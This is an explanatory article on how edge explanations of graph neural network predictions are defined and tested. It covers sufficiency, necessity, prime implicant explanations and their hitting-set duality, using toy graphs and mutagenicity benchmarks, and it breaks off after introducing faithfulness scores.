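# Necessary and sufficient edge explanations of graph neural network predictions

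## What is a graph neural network, and what does an edge explanation claim about its prediction?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each node usually has a short list of numbers, called its features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are chemical bonds, and the features record the element. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one paper cites another. A GNN can predict something about a single node (such as a paper's research field), a possible edge, or the whole graph (such as whether a molecule is toxic).

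A graph neural network's predictions are as hard to explain as those of other neural networks. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method for explaining them, and many others have followed. An explainer takes one prediction and identifies the part of the graph that mattered for it, typically a handful of edges. The result is often a drawing of a molecule with a few bonds in bold. Such a drawing can mean more than one thing because of what edges do inside the network.

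### Message passing

Edges carry information between neighbours. The network gives each node a starting vector, computed from its features, and then revises all the vectors in a series of layers. Ying and colleagues split a layer into three steps. A function MSG computes a message for each pair of joined nodes. A function AGG combines the messages that arrive at a node, for instance by adding or averaging them, so that their order makes no difference. A function UPDATE then merges the combined message with the node's old vector. In one formula:

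$$h_i^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_i^{(k)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{(k)}, h_j^{(k)}) : j \in N(i)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector of node i after k layers, and N(i) is the set of its neighbours. Training adjusts the parameters of these functions, which are the same for every node. The well-known architectures (GCN, GIN, attention networks) define the three functions differently.

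In this example, three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have the single features 1, 2 and 3. Each message is the neighbour's number, AGG adds the messages, and UPDATE subtracts the node's own number and replaces any negative result with zero. In the first layer, A receives 2 from B and subtracts its own 1, which gives 1. B receives 1 + 3 = 4 and subtracts 2, which gives 2. C receives 2 and subtracts 3, which gives −1, so its new number is 0. A second layer applies the same rule to the new numbers. The table gives the results for this graph and for the same graph without the edge B–C.

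| Node | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 without B–C | Layer 2 without B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A real network has learned weights and longer vectors (16 numbers per node in several of the experiments below), but the arithmetic has the same form. The row for A shows that deleting the edge B–C, which does not touch A, leaves A's number unchanged after one layer but changes it after two. This is because the deletion changes B's number in the first layer, and the second layer uses B's number to compute A's.

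In node classification, the network predicts a node's class from that node's final vector. Information moves one edge per layer, so in a network with L layers only the nodes within L steps can influence the prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats this L-hop neighbourhood as the real input, and an explainer can ignore everything outside it. L is usually small. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) finds that the accuracy of standard designs falls once they have more than a few layers, because repeated mixing makes the nodes' vectors too alike.

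In graph classification, any edge in the graph may affect the prediction, because the network pools the final vectors of all nodes into one, by summing or averaging, and classifies the result. Suppose the toy network sums its three numbers and outputs "yes" when the total is above 2. It then outputs "yes" for the full graph (1 + 0 + 2 = 3) and "no" for the graph without B–C (0 + 1 + 0 = 1). The edges that affect the prediction also need not be connected to each other, since two distant parts of a molecule can both contribute to the pooled vector. When the network classifies a single node, by contrast, messages have to reach that node along connected paths.

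### From scores to a set of edges

An explainer outputs an edge mask, which assigns a number to each edge. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft masks, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from hard masks, which contain only zeros and ones. In a hard mask, the edges with a one form the explanation, R. Flipping every value gives the complement, C, which is the rest of the input graph. If R in the toy graph is the edge B–C, then C is the edge A–B. Some explainers also mask node features, but an edge explanation selects only edges.

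Most methods first compute a soft score for each edge, and someone then has to choose which edges to keep. They can keep the edges that score above a threshold, or the k highest-scoring edges. If four edges score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two of them and a top-3 rule keeps three, so the same scores yield two different explanations.

Papers differ in how they choose the size of an explanation. On artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the pattern they had planted, which a user with a real graph would not know. On molecules they set it to 10. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the top 25% of edges. Tan and colleagues keep the edges that their own method scores above 0.5, so the size varies, but they allow GNNExplainer 15 edges per molecule. These molecules average about 31 edges, so the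 rules range from about eight edges to about half the molecule. Two published explanations may therefore differ partly because of the size rule rather than the network.

All the methods so far are post hoc, meaning that they probe a finished network from outside. A self-explainable GNN has the explanation built in. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the design as f(G) = g(e(G)). An extractor e scores the nodes or edges of the graph G, a threshold or top-k rule turns the scores into a subgraph R, and a classifier g makes the prediction from R. This design is appealing because the classifier works from the same subgraph the user sees. However, the extractor processes all of G to choose R, and the information that led to its choice need not be in R.

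### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility, and people easily confuse the two. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the network reached its prediction, which is roughly the definition in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025). It is plausible if it convinces a human. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a common measure of plausibility, which is the share of the explanation's edges that belong to a structure people have marked as the right answer.

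Three datasets with such a right answer recur in this literature:

- BA-Shapes is one artificial graph, in which 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangular roof) hang on a random graph of 300 nodes. The network must tell whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or in none.
- Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and the network must tell ring nodes from tree nodes.
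- Mutag, also called Mutagenicity, holds 4,337 molecules, with a label for whether each causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*.

For the first two datasets, the right answer is the house or the ring, because the designers put it there. For Mutag, the right answer comes from chemistry. Researchers usually choose a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, NO2) on a six-carbon benzene ring, a structure that chemists associate with mutagenic compounds.

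Tan and colleagues found that 448 of the 2,401 mutagens in the data contain the annotated nitro-on-benzene structure and 1,953 do not, while 83 harmless molecules also contain it. So in about four out of five cases where a network correctly calls a molecule mutagenic, the annotated structure is absent. Other annotations cover more structures. *NICE* (2026) counts amino groups (NH2) as well as nitro groups. *Ising on the Graph* (2024) uses a curated version of 1,768 molecules with five kinds of group. It notes that the annotations are still incomplete in places, because whether a chlorine atom makes a molecule mutagenic depends on the atoms around it, which the annotation leaves out. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) cites a list of 39 structures linked to mutagenicity.

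Tan and colleagues reject the amino group because it needs activation by enzymes to become fully mutagenic, and the 1991 study they credit with the data left such activation out. This argument is weaker than it looks, because *NICE* credits the same 4,337 molecules to a different study, from 2005. Tan and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that amino groups barely correlate with the labels. They dropped every molecule that breaks the nitro-on-benzene rule, leaving a subset of 2,301 molecules, called Mutag0, in which the structure and the label coincide perfectly.

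Even there, the annotation describes the data, not the trained network. Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons why the annotation may not match what the network uses. Several patterns may each be enough to produce the right label, and the network may have learned only one of them. Or the network may be a poor predictor that relies on something else. BA-Shapes has the first problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the whole house leads the network to the correct class in nearly all cases, but so does the square or the triangle alone. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower for missing the rest of the house, even though it might be right about the network.

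In its experiments on Mutag0, *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) deleted at most one edge per molecule, which was enough to turn every "mutagenic" prediction into "non-mutagenic". The annotated structure has nine bonds: six in the ring, two in the nitro group and one between them. A one-edge explanation can therefore match at most a ninth of the annotated structure, even though deleting that edge changes the prediction.

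The opposite failure, in which a misleading explanation matches the human annotations well, is more worrying. In their 2026 experiments, Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explainable GNNs to output subgraphs very close to the annotations while the networks also relied on attributes outside them. Ordinary explainers provide milder evidence. Longa and colleagues ran twelve of them on eight architectures and ranked the results by plausibility and by fidelity, a measure of how the prediction responds when the network gets only the explanation or only the rest. In graph classification, the combination of explainer and architecture that ranked first for plausibility used plain gradients, while the one that ranked first for fidelity used Integrated Gradients.

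Annotations are still useful. If only one structure separates the classes and the network is highly accurate, it must be responding to that structure, part of it, or something correlated with it. An explanation that highlights something else entirely is therefore worth checking. However, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) note in *WOMBAT* that a strange explanation cannot by itself show whether the explainer has failed or the network has learned a shortcut. The benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) treats plausibility as a test of the trained network rather than of the explanation, which makes sense only if the explanation is already known to be faithful.

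One way around this is to test the network directly. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) tested a network trained on mutagenicity data on 6,000 graphs with set numbers of nitro groups. The network's confidence in "mutagen" rose with the number of nitro groups, and without enough of them it leaned towards "non-mutagen". This is evidence about the network itself, but it describes an average tendency and does not identify the bonds behind a particular prediction. Matuszek and colleagues went further and built 14 GNNs with weights set by hand, each to detect one known chemical pattern, so that the right explanation is a fact about the network. It remains unclear how far an explainer's performance on such networks indicates its performance on trained ones, whose rules nobody specified.

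For an ordinary trained GNN, there is no such record to check against, but we can edit the graph and run the network again. Suppose the network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, and the explanation names the bonds of the ring and its nitro group. We can delete every other bond and check whether the network still predicts "mutagenic". We can then restore the molecule, delete only the named bonds, and check whether the prediction changes.

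## What is the difference between edges that are enough and edges whose removal changes the answer?

Sufficiency and necessity are separate tests, and a set of edges R can easily pass one and fail the other. Let f(S) be the class that the network predicts when the graph G keeps all its nodes but only the edges in S, so f(G) is the original prediction. R is sufficient if keeping only its edges preserves the prediction, that is, if f(R) = f(G). It is necessary if deleting its edges changes the prediction, that is, if f(G∖R) ≠ f(G).

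The whole graph always passes the sufficiency test, and as Tan and colleagues point out, it is useless as an explanation. Explainers therefore look for small sets. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, define a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, and a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the graph that alters it. If deleting edges is the only permitted change, the two definitions become

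$$R_{\text{keep}} = \arg\min_{R \subseteq G} |R| \ \text{ such that } f(R) = f(G)$$

$$R_{\text{remove}} = \arg\min_{R \subseteq G} |R| \ \text{ such that } f(G \setminus R) \neq f(G)$$

where |R| is the number of edges in R.

A set to keep always exists, because G itself qualifies, but a set to remove may not. Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, give an example in which a node is green if it belongs to a certain pattern and yellow otherwise. One yellow node is a single edge short of the pattern, so adding that edge would turn it green, but no deletion can. Deletion can also fail to change the answer when a network has a default class. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that outputs class 0 unless the graph contains evidence for class 1. Without such evidence, the network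 outputs class 0 even with every edge deleted, so the smallest set to keep is empty, and an explainer that always returns ten edges will return ten irrelevant ones.

### Two rules on three edges

Suppose a graph has three edges, a, b and c. One network outputs "yes" only if both a and b are present, and another outputs "yes" if at least one of them is. Edge c makes no difference to either. With three edges there are eight possible sets to keep:

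| Edges kept | a AND b | a OR b |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes | yes |
| a, b | yes | yes |
| a, c | no | yes |
| b, c | no | yes |
| a | no | yes |
| b | no | yes |
| c | no | no |
| none | no | no |

Under the AND rule, the smallest set to keep is {a, b}, since neither edge gives "yes" without the other. Deleting just one of them changes the answer. Under the OR rule, the sizes are reversed. Keeping either edge is enough to preserve the "yes", so we have to delete both to change it.

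The three-node network from the previous section can follow either rule, depending on its threshold. Its three numbers sum to 3 with both edges, 1 with either edge alone, and 0 with neither. With the threshold at 2, as before, "yes" requires both edges. If we lower the threshold to 0.5 and change nothing else, either edge alone is enough for "yes".

A larger pattern can act as an AND of more edges. If a network responded only to the complete nitro-on-benzene structure, the smallest set to keep would have nine bonds and the smallest set to remove would have one. Kosan and colleagues found similar evidence when they ran CF-GNNExplainer, which searches for edges to delete, on the six-edge rings of Tree-Cycles. When the method changed a prediction, it deleted 1.03 edges on average, all in the ring. But it succeeded for only about half the nodes, and the average excludes the failures, some of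 which may need more deletions.

There is also some evidence of redundancy. Kosan and colleagues deleted factual explanations from their graphs and found that few predictions changed, though more changed as they deleted more edges. An OR rule would produce this result, because deleting one sufficient set leaves another intact. An explainer that had picked some irrelevant edges would also produce it, so the result is only suggestive.

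### How the two kinds of set are related

Both rules in the table are monotone, meaning that adding an edge never turns a "yes" into a "no". For a monotone rule, deleting edges changes a "yes" exactly when at least one edge is deleted from every sufficient set. The answer stays "yes" if any sufficient set is left intact, and otherwise the remaining edges cannot produce a "yes". A set of edges that overlaps every sufficient set is called a hitting set of the sufficient sets, so the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the answer is the smallest hitting set.

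*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses this relationship for classifiers with ordinary features. In one example, features 2 and 3 form the only minimal sufficient set, and changing either one flips the class, as in the AND rule. The paper's version does not require a monotone classifier, because its definitions consider every value the other features could take.

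So conjunctions make removal sets small, and redundancy makes them large if the alternatives do not overlap. They do overlap in the houses of BA-Shapes, where *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that the square or the triangle alone was usually enough. If the network's rule were exactly "square or triangle", the smallest set to keep would be the triangle's three edges, but deleting the one edge that the two shapes share would break both. CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 63% of BA-Shapes nodes, and needed only 1.37 deletions on average for those nodes.

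The smallest set of edges to keep contains every edge of one sufficient combination but leaves out the alternatives. The smallest set to remove breaks every sufficient combination but may include only one edge from each. Unless the drawing is labeled with the criterion used, a user who sees a single bold bond cannot tell whether that bond is enough for the prediction or is one part of a larger structure.

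### Smallest and minimal

A qualifying set of edges is smallest if no other qualifying set has fewer edges. It is minimal if removing any of its edges makes it fail the test. Every smallest set is minimal, but not every minimal set is smallest. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe a classifier that rejects a college applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The failed essay and interview are sufficient for the rejection. So are the SAT score, the grade average and the failed interview together. Both sets are minimal, but the second is not smallest because it has three elements and the first has two.

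Minimality is easy to check when the test is monotone. Marques-Silva (2023) explains in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that it is then enough to try dropping each element once, so a set of ten edges takes ten checks. But a graph neural network may not be monotone. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for an even number of edges. Dropping either edge from {a, b} changes the answer, which makes the set look minimal, but dropping both restores the "yes". Kosan and colleagues saw a milder version, in which adding more of an explainer's top-ranked edges sometimes reduced the share of explanations that passed the sufficiency test.

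Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction is harder still. Verma and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. Published explanations are therefore usually small sets found by a search, and they may not be the smallest. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on Mutag0, CF-GNNExplainer returned 7.7 bonds per molecule on average, whereas the 2026 experiments described earlier never needed to delete more than one bond. Each study trained its own networks, so the comparison is rough, but such a large gap suggests that many of the 7.7 bonds were unnecessary.

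*Measuring What Matters* (2026) ranks edges by their scores and counts how many it must delete, from the top down, before the prediction changes. This common shortcut can mislead because the count depends on the ranking as well as on the network. If an explainer ranks the edges c, a, b under the AND rule, the count is two, although deleting a alone would have changed the prediction.

The other shortcut is occlusion, which *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes as a simple baseline. Occlusion deletes one edge at a time and records how the output changes. Under the OR rule, no single deletion changes the class, so a and b look as irrelevant as c. Recording the network's numerical output sometimes reveals an effect that the class doesn't show. In the three-node network with the lower threshold, deleting either edge reduces the sum from 3 to 1, though the answer is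 still "yes".

### The complement

The necessity test for R runs the network on the complement C and checks whether the prediction is different. The sufficiency test for C runs the network on the same graph and checks whether the prediction is the same. R therefore fails the necessity test exactly when C passes the sufficiency test:

$$f(G \setminus R) = f(G) \iff f(C) = f(G)$$

PN, the share of explanations that pass the necessity test, therefore equals one minus the PS of their complements. For counterfactual methods, Kosan and colleagues report the PS of the complement, which is how often the edited graph keeps the original prediction, so lower is better. RCExplainer, which did best in most of their graph-classification tests, scored 0.91 on a set of molecules labelled by their activity against HIV. It failed to find a deletion that changed the prediction for about nine molecules in ten.

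An explanation and its complement can both pass the same test. Under the OR rule, {a} and {b, c} are each sufficient, but neither passes the necessity test. Under the AND rule, both pass the necessity test, but neither is sufficient. So an explanation's preserving the prediction is no evidence that the rest of the graph would fail to preserve it.

The identity also means that the smallest set of edges to remove is the complement of the largest set that gives a different prediction. A search for edges to keep ends at the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, while a search for edges to remove ends at the largest subgraph that changes it. A graph with m edges has 2^m subsets of edges, or about 2.1 billion for a molecule with 31 bonds. Each test runs the network on only one of them, so neither shows what the network would predict if some of the deleted edges were restored.

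### What "necessary" means

Tan and colleagues take the word "necessary" from logic, where N is a necessary condition for S if S cannot occur without N. By this definition, a single edge would be necessary only if the network never gave the prediction without it, so the edge would belong to every sufficient set. The necessity test is weaker because it checks only one of the many graphs that lack the explanation.

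Removing a set of edges can change the answer even if none of the edges is indispensable. Under the OR rule, {a, b} is a minimal set of this kind, but either edge is enough for the network to output "yes", so the output requires only "a or b". Darwiche and Ji accordingly read a sufficient set as a list joined by "and", and a necessary set as a list joined by "or". In their example of a rejected applicant, the failed interview is in both minimal sufficient sets, so passing the interview would have reversed the decision. Raising the SAT score and passing the essay would together have reversed it too, but neither would have alone.

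An edge may not be indispensable even if deleting it alone changes the prediction. Suppose the three-node network classifies node B and outputs "yes" if B's final number is above zero. In the full graph that number is 0, so the prediction is "no". Deleting the edge B–C raises it to 1 and changes the prediction to "yes", so B–C passes the necessity test. But if we also delete A–B, B's number returns to 0 and the prediction returns to "no", so the network can predict "no" without B–C. With a monotone rule this cannot happen, and single deletions do identify the indispensable edges.

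Other researchers use "necessary" for different tests. Deng and Shen (2024), in *Self-Interpretable Graph Learning with Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, train a self-explainable network by deleting edges from the explanation and expecting the prediction to get worse. In their example, a machine-learning researcher forms a triangle with two coauthors, and deleting one edge breaks up the research group. Under the OR rule, the explanation {a} would pass their test, because deleting a from it leaves nothing. It would still fail the necessity test, because b remains in the full graph. Their idea of necessity is closer to the minimality of a sufficient set.

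*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines necessity as a probability. It compares the explanation with every other possible set of edges, and criticises Tan and colleagues' method for sampling only one alternative. If every alternative counts equally, {a, b} scores 6/7 under the AND rule, because six of its seven alternatives give "no", and {a} scores 2/7 under the OR rule, because two of its seven do. In the necessity test, {a, b} would pass and {a} would fail. The score cannot reach 1 on this weighting, because the original graph is one of the alternatives and always gives the original prediction. The scores depend partly on how the researcher weights the alternatives when sampling them.

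### Which one to use

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) argues that an importance score has meaning only relative to a question about the model. Marques-Silva matches sufficient sets to "Why?" and sets of changes to "Why not?". A chemist who wants to know what evidence supports a "mutagenic" prediction, perhaps to compare it with structures known to be toxic, should look for bonds to keep, while one who wants to know what would make the network call the molecule harmless should look for bonds to remove. Verma and colleagues see the particular advantage of such counterfactual explanations in drug discovery as suggesting how to alter a promising compound.

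The suggestion may not be practical, however, because deleting a bond often splits a molecule into pieces. Kosan and colleagues examined the molecules that RCExplainer had edited in the Mutagenicity data and found that only 70 were connected, compared with about 233 if they had been connected as often as the originals. The deleted bonds show what the network's prediction depends on, but a chemist would still have to work out whether any real compound matches the edit.

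An explanation that identifies one kind of edge can be a poor guide to the other. On Mutag0, Tan and colleagues found that deleting the bonds chosen by CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 96% of the molecules. Keeping only those bonds preserved the prediction for just 7%, so they were rarely sufficient.

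## Is a set of edges sufficient if restoring other edges can change the prediction?

The sufficiency test runs the network once, on a graph that contains only the explanation. One run is enough for a monotone rule, but with other rules a set of edges can pass the test even though restoring other parts of the original graph can change the prediction.

Suppose a graph has the edges a, b and c, and a network outputs "yes" if a is present and, in addition, either c is present or b is absent. In symbols, the rule is a AND (c OR NOT b). We might picture a as a bond in a toxic group, b as the bond to a second group that masks the toxicity, and c as the bond to a third group that cancels the masking. Without a, the answer is always "no". With a, it depends on the other two edges:

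| Edges kept | Prediction |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes |
| a, c | yes |
| a, b | no |
| a | yes |

The smallest set of edges that preserves the "yes" when all others are deleted is {a}. Restoring b changes the prediction to "no", and restoring c as well changes it back. The original graph contains b, so its "yes" depends on c, which the explanation {a} leaves out. Keeping a alone preserves the prediction only because the test also deletes b.

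The earlier example, where the three-node network classifies node B, has the same problem. The prediction is "no" with both edges and with neither, so the smallest set to keep is empty. In the full graph, however, edge B–C keeps the prediction at "no", and an empty explanation omits it.

### Prime implicant explanations

A stricter definition requires the prediction to survive whatever combination of the other edges we put back. R is a prime implicant explanation if it satisfies two conditions:

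$$\text{(1)}\quad f(S) = f(G)\ \text{ for every } S \text{ with } R \subseteq S \subseteq G$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \text{no proper subset of } R \text{ satisfies (1)}$$

The name comes from logic, where an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true. A prime implicant is an implicant that no longer guarantees this if any condition is removed. Researchers also use the names "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason".

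In the example, {a} fails condition 1 because {a, b} lies between it and the full graph and gives "no". The set {a, c} satisfies condition 1 because the only graphs to check, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, both give "yes". Removing either a or c would break the condition, so {a, c} is a prime implicant explanation, and it is the only one. For node B in the three-node network, the only one is {B–C}. For monotone rules, the explanations stay the same. Under the OR rule of the previous section, {a} and {b} are both prime implicant explanations, and under the AND rule, {a, b} is.

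The guarantee covers only the edges of the original graph. If we could also add new edges, we could attach a pattern that the network associates with the other class, and perhaps no explanation would be sufficient.

If R satisfies Condition 1, so does every set that contains R, because a larger set leaves fewer combinations to check. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that this is true of any classifier, monotone or not. Dropping each edge once is therefore always enough to check that R is minimal, whereas it is not always enough under the ordinary sufficiency test.

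Checking every combination of restored edges involves many graphs, while the ordinary test needs only one. For a molecule with 31 bonds and an explanation of nine, the other 22 bonds give 2^22 subgraphs to check, or about 4.2 million.

Checking a random sample of subgraphs takes less computation than checking them all, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) scores sufficiency this way. Azzolin and colleagues' 2026 Extension Sufficiency Test, described in a later section, uses extended subgraphs for a related purpose. Sampling works well when many combinations change the prediction. For example, one of the four subgraphs that contain {a} gives "no", so ten random draws would all miss it only about 6% of the time. But if only one subgraph in 4.2 million changes the prediction, a sample of a thousand will almost certainly miss it, and the explanation will wrongly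 appear sufficient.

### Hitting sets in both directions

The hitting-set relationship between removals and sufficient sets in the previous section relied on monotone rules. Prime implicant explanations extend it to every network, provided we look at minimal deletions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved it for classifiers with ordinary features, and it carries over to graphs if we treat each edge of G as a feature with two values, present and absent. It has two halves:

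- The minimal sets of edges whose removal changes the prediction are the minimal hitting sets of the prime implicant explanations.
- The prime implicant explanations are the minimal hitting sets of those removals.

In the example, the only prime implicant explanation is {a, c}. The minimal sets that share an edge with it are {a} and {c}, and these are also the minimal removals that change the answer. Deleting a leaves {b, c} and deleting c leaves {a, b}, both of which give "no", while deleting only b leaves the answer at "yes". Conversely, the only minimal set that shares an edge with both {a} and {c} is {a, c}, the original explanation.

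To see why the first half holds, suppose that deleting a set D of edges changes the prediction. The remaining graph cannot contain a prime implicant explanation, because such an explanation would guarantee the original prediction. D must therefore include at least one edge from every prime implicant explanation.

Now suppose instead that D is a minimal set that includes at least one edge from every prime implicant explanation. The graph left after deleting D contains no complete prime implicant explanation, so it does not guarantee the original prediction. The prediction must therefore differ either for this graph or for some graph made by restoring part of D. By the first step, the edges still missing from the graph with the different prediction also include at least one edge from every prime implicant explanation. Since D is minimal, those missing edges must be all of D, so deleting D changes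 the prediction.

The word "minimal" matters because deleting a larger set may leave the prediction unchanged. The set {b, c} shares edge c with {a, c}, but deleting both b and c leaves {a}, and the prediction stays at "yes". Deleting c alone would have changed the prediction.

The duality fails if we replace prime implicant explanations with sets that merely pass the sufficiency test. The only minimal set to keep is {a}, and the only minimal set that intersects it is also {a}, so the list of removals omits {c}. The argument fails at its first step because deleting c leaves {a, b}, which contains the supposedly sufficient {a} but still gives "no".

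Even when restoring edges can change the prediction, removing at least one edge from every sufficient set always changes it. If the remaining graph preserved the prediction, that graph would be a sufficient set from which no edge had been removed, which is a contradiction. Someone who works from keep-only explanations will therefore find removals that change the prediction, but may miss others, including smaller ones.

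A small decision tree in the paper by Ignatiev and colleagues shows how useful the duality is as a check. The tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for long items and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, it therefore predicts "read". The paper gives "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient reason for this prediction, but "short and by a known author" is another. With only the first reason, the duality would imply that turning the item into a follow-up is enough to change the prediction, yet the tree still predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author. With both reasons, the duality gives the correct minimal changes, which are making the item long or making it a follow-up by an unknown author.

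The proof uses a result about fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. When a device malfunctions, a conflict is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the malfunction. Reiter showed that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. In a graph, we treat each edge as a component that works when it is present, and a changed prediction as the malfunction. Conflicts are then prime implicant explanations, and diagnoses are minimal removals.

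If deleting a single edge changes the prediction, that edge belongs to every prime implicant explanation. Each of the one-bond deletions on Mutag0 described earlier therefore identifies a bond that every such explanation of that molecule must include, but doesn't show which other bonds are needed.

Marques-Silva also shows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change. In our example, a and c appear in both kinds of set and b appears in neither. Yet b does affect the network's output, since deleting b once c is gone restores the "yes". An edge that counts against a prediction can therefore be absent from every explanation of either kind. To learn about the masking group as well, a chemist would have to ask a different question, such as which bonds would change the prediction if c were missing.

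### Trivial explanations

Most explainers look for the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, without checking whether restoring other edges would change it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, call such a subgraph a trivial explanation and study what it can reveal. A trivial explanation is the same as the factual explanation of the previous section, except that it can leave out nodes as well as edges.

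They first prove that popular self-explainable GNNs train towards trivial explanations. These networks minimise the sum of two terms, one for prediction errors and one for the size of the selected subgraph. If the extractor gives each edge a score of exactly zero or one, the sum for one common design becomes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\frac{|R|}{|E|}$$

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph and λ sets the weight of the size penalty. Another family of designs penalises information instead of size, but under similar assumptions its penalty is also proportional to |R|. If the network always predicts correctly, the error term is already as low as it can be, and only the size of R is left to reduce. The lowest total then comes from the smallest subgraph that gives the right label. Real networks make errors and produce intermediate scores, so the theorem describes what the training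 aims for and not what it achieves. The authors expect their findings to apply to many post hoc explainers too, because methods such as GNNExplainer also search for a minimal subgraph.

A trivial explanation can be the same for networks that follow different rules. The paper compares two classifiers:

- One outputs "yes" if the graph has at least one edge (∃x∃y E(x,y) in logical notation).
- The other outputs "yes" if every node has at least one edge (∀x∃y E(x,y)).

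Both classifiers output "yes" for a triangle, and for both, the smallest subgraph that preserves the answer is any one edge with its two end nodes. The same holds for every graph that both label "yes". When both output "no", the trivial explanations are again identical, since any single node is enough. A user could compare explanations for every graph on which the classifiers agree and never discover that they follow different rules. Pooling the explanations into a summary of each model wouldn't help, because the pools would be identical.

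Prime implicant explanations do distinguish the two classifiers. Each edge of the triangle is a prime implicant explanation for the classifier that looks for any edge. An explanation for the classifier that checks every node must contain two edges, which together reach all three nodes. If it contained only one, restoring the third node without its edges would leave that node isolated and change the prediction to "no".

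The ordinary sufficiency test fails to distinguish these two classifiers only if nodes can be dropped. If we keep every node and delete only edges, as in the earlier examples, keeping only one edge of the triangle leaves the third node isolated. The smallest sufficient set then has two edges for one classifier and one edge for the other, so the test would distinguish them. The test's weakness can still appear when only edges are deleted, as a AND (c OR NOT b) shows, but how often it appears depends on what an explainer deletes.

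Another of the paper's examples is a graph with three nodes, u1, u2 and u3, and a single edge between u1 and u2. The classifier that checks every node outputs "no" because u3 is isolated. But u1 on its own is also a valid trivial explanation, because deleting everything else isolates it and so produces a "no". The prime implicant explanation is u3 alone, because the output stays "no" whatever else we restore. The node u1 does not qualify because it stops being isolated once we restore u2 and their edge.

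The paper also proves that prime implicant explanations, taken over all graphs, reveal at least as much about a classifier as trivial explanations do. Every trivial explanation R is itself a graph, and no smaller part of it gives the same label, so R is a prime implicant explanation of itself. So two classifiers with the same prime implicant explanations for all graphs also have the same trivial explanations.

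### When the two definitions agree

In many benchmarks, the task is to decide whether a graph contains a certain motif, such as a house or a ring. Azzolin and colleagues prove that when the network's rule has this form and its prediction is "yes", every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant explanation, so the definition that takes less computation can be used instead. Once the kept subgraph contains the motif, restoring the rest of the graph cannot remove it. Every part of the explanation is also needed, because no smaller subgraph gives "yes".

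This works when the motif consists of edges that must be present. The theorem covers any rule of the form "there are nodes such that ...", which can also require two nodes not to be joined. For rules with that requirement, the argument fails if an explainer can delete edges one at a time. Suppose a network predicts "yes" when two people share a friend but are not friends themselves, and the graph consists of a triangle and a separate chain of three people. The full graph gets a "yes" because of the chain. But keeping only two edges of the triangle also gives "yes", because the third edge has been deleted, and restoring it removes the pattern. The two triangle edges are therefore a smallest sufficient set, even though they play no part in the full graph's "yes". The theorem holds for these rules only if a subgraph must retain every original edge between the nodes it keeps.

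The match also depends on the network having learned the motif rule, and its accuracy on a motif dataset does not establish that it has. Kosan and colleagues observed non-monotone behaviour, which suggests that trained networks can deviate from that rule.

### One edge with a faithfulness score of zero

Even where the two definitions agree, a trivial explanation can get the lowest possible score for faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues measure faithfulness by altering the graph at random. Let s be the share of alterations to the complement that change the label, and n the share of alterations to the explanation that do. Their scores are

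$$\mathrm{Suf} = e^{-s}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec} = 1 - e^{-n}$$

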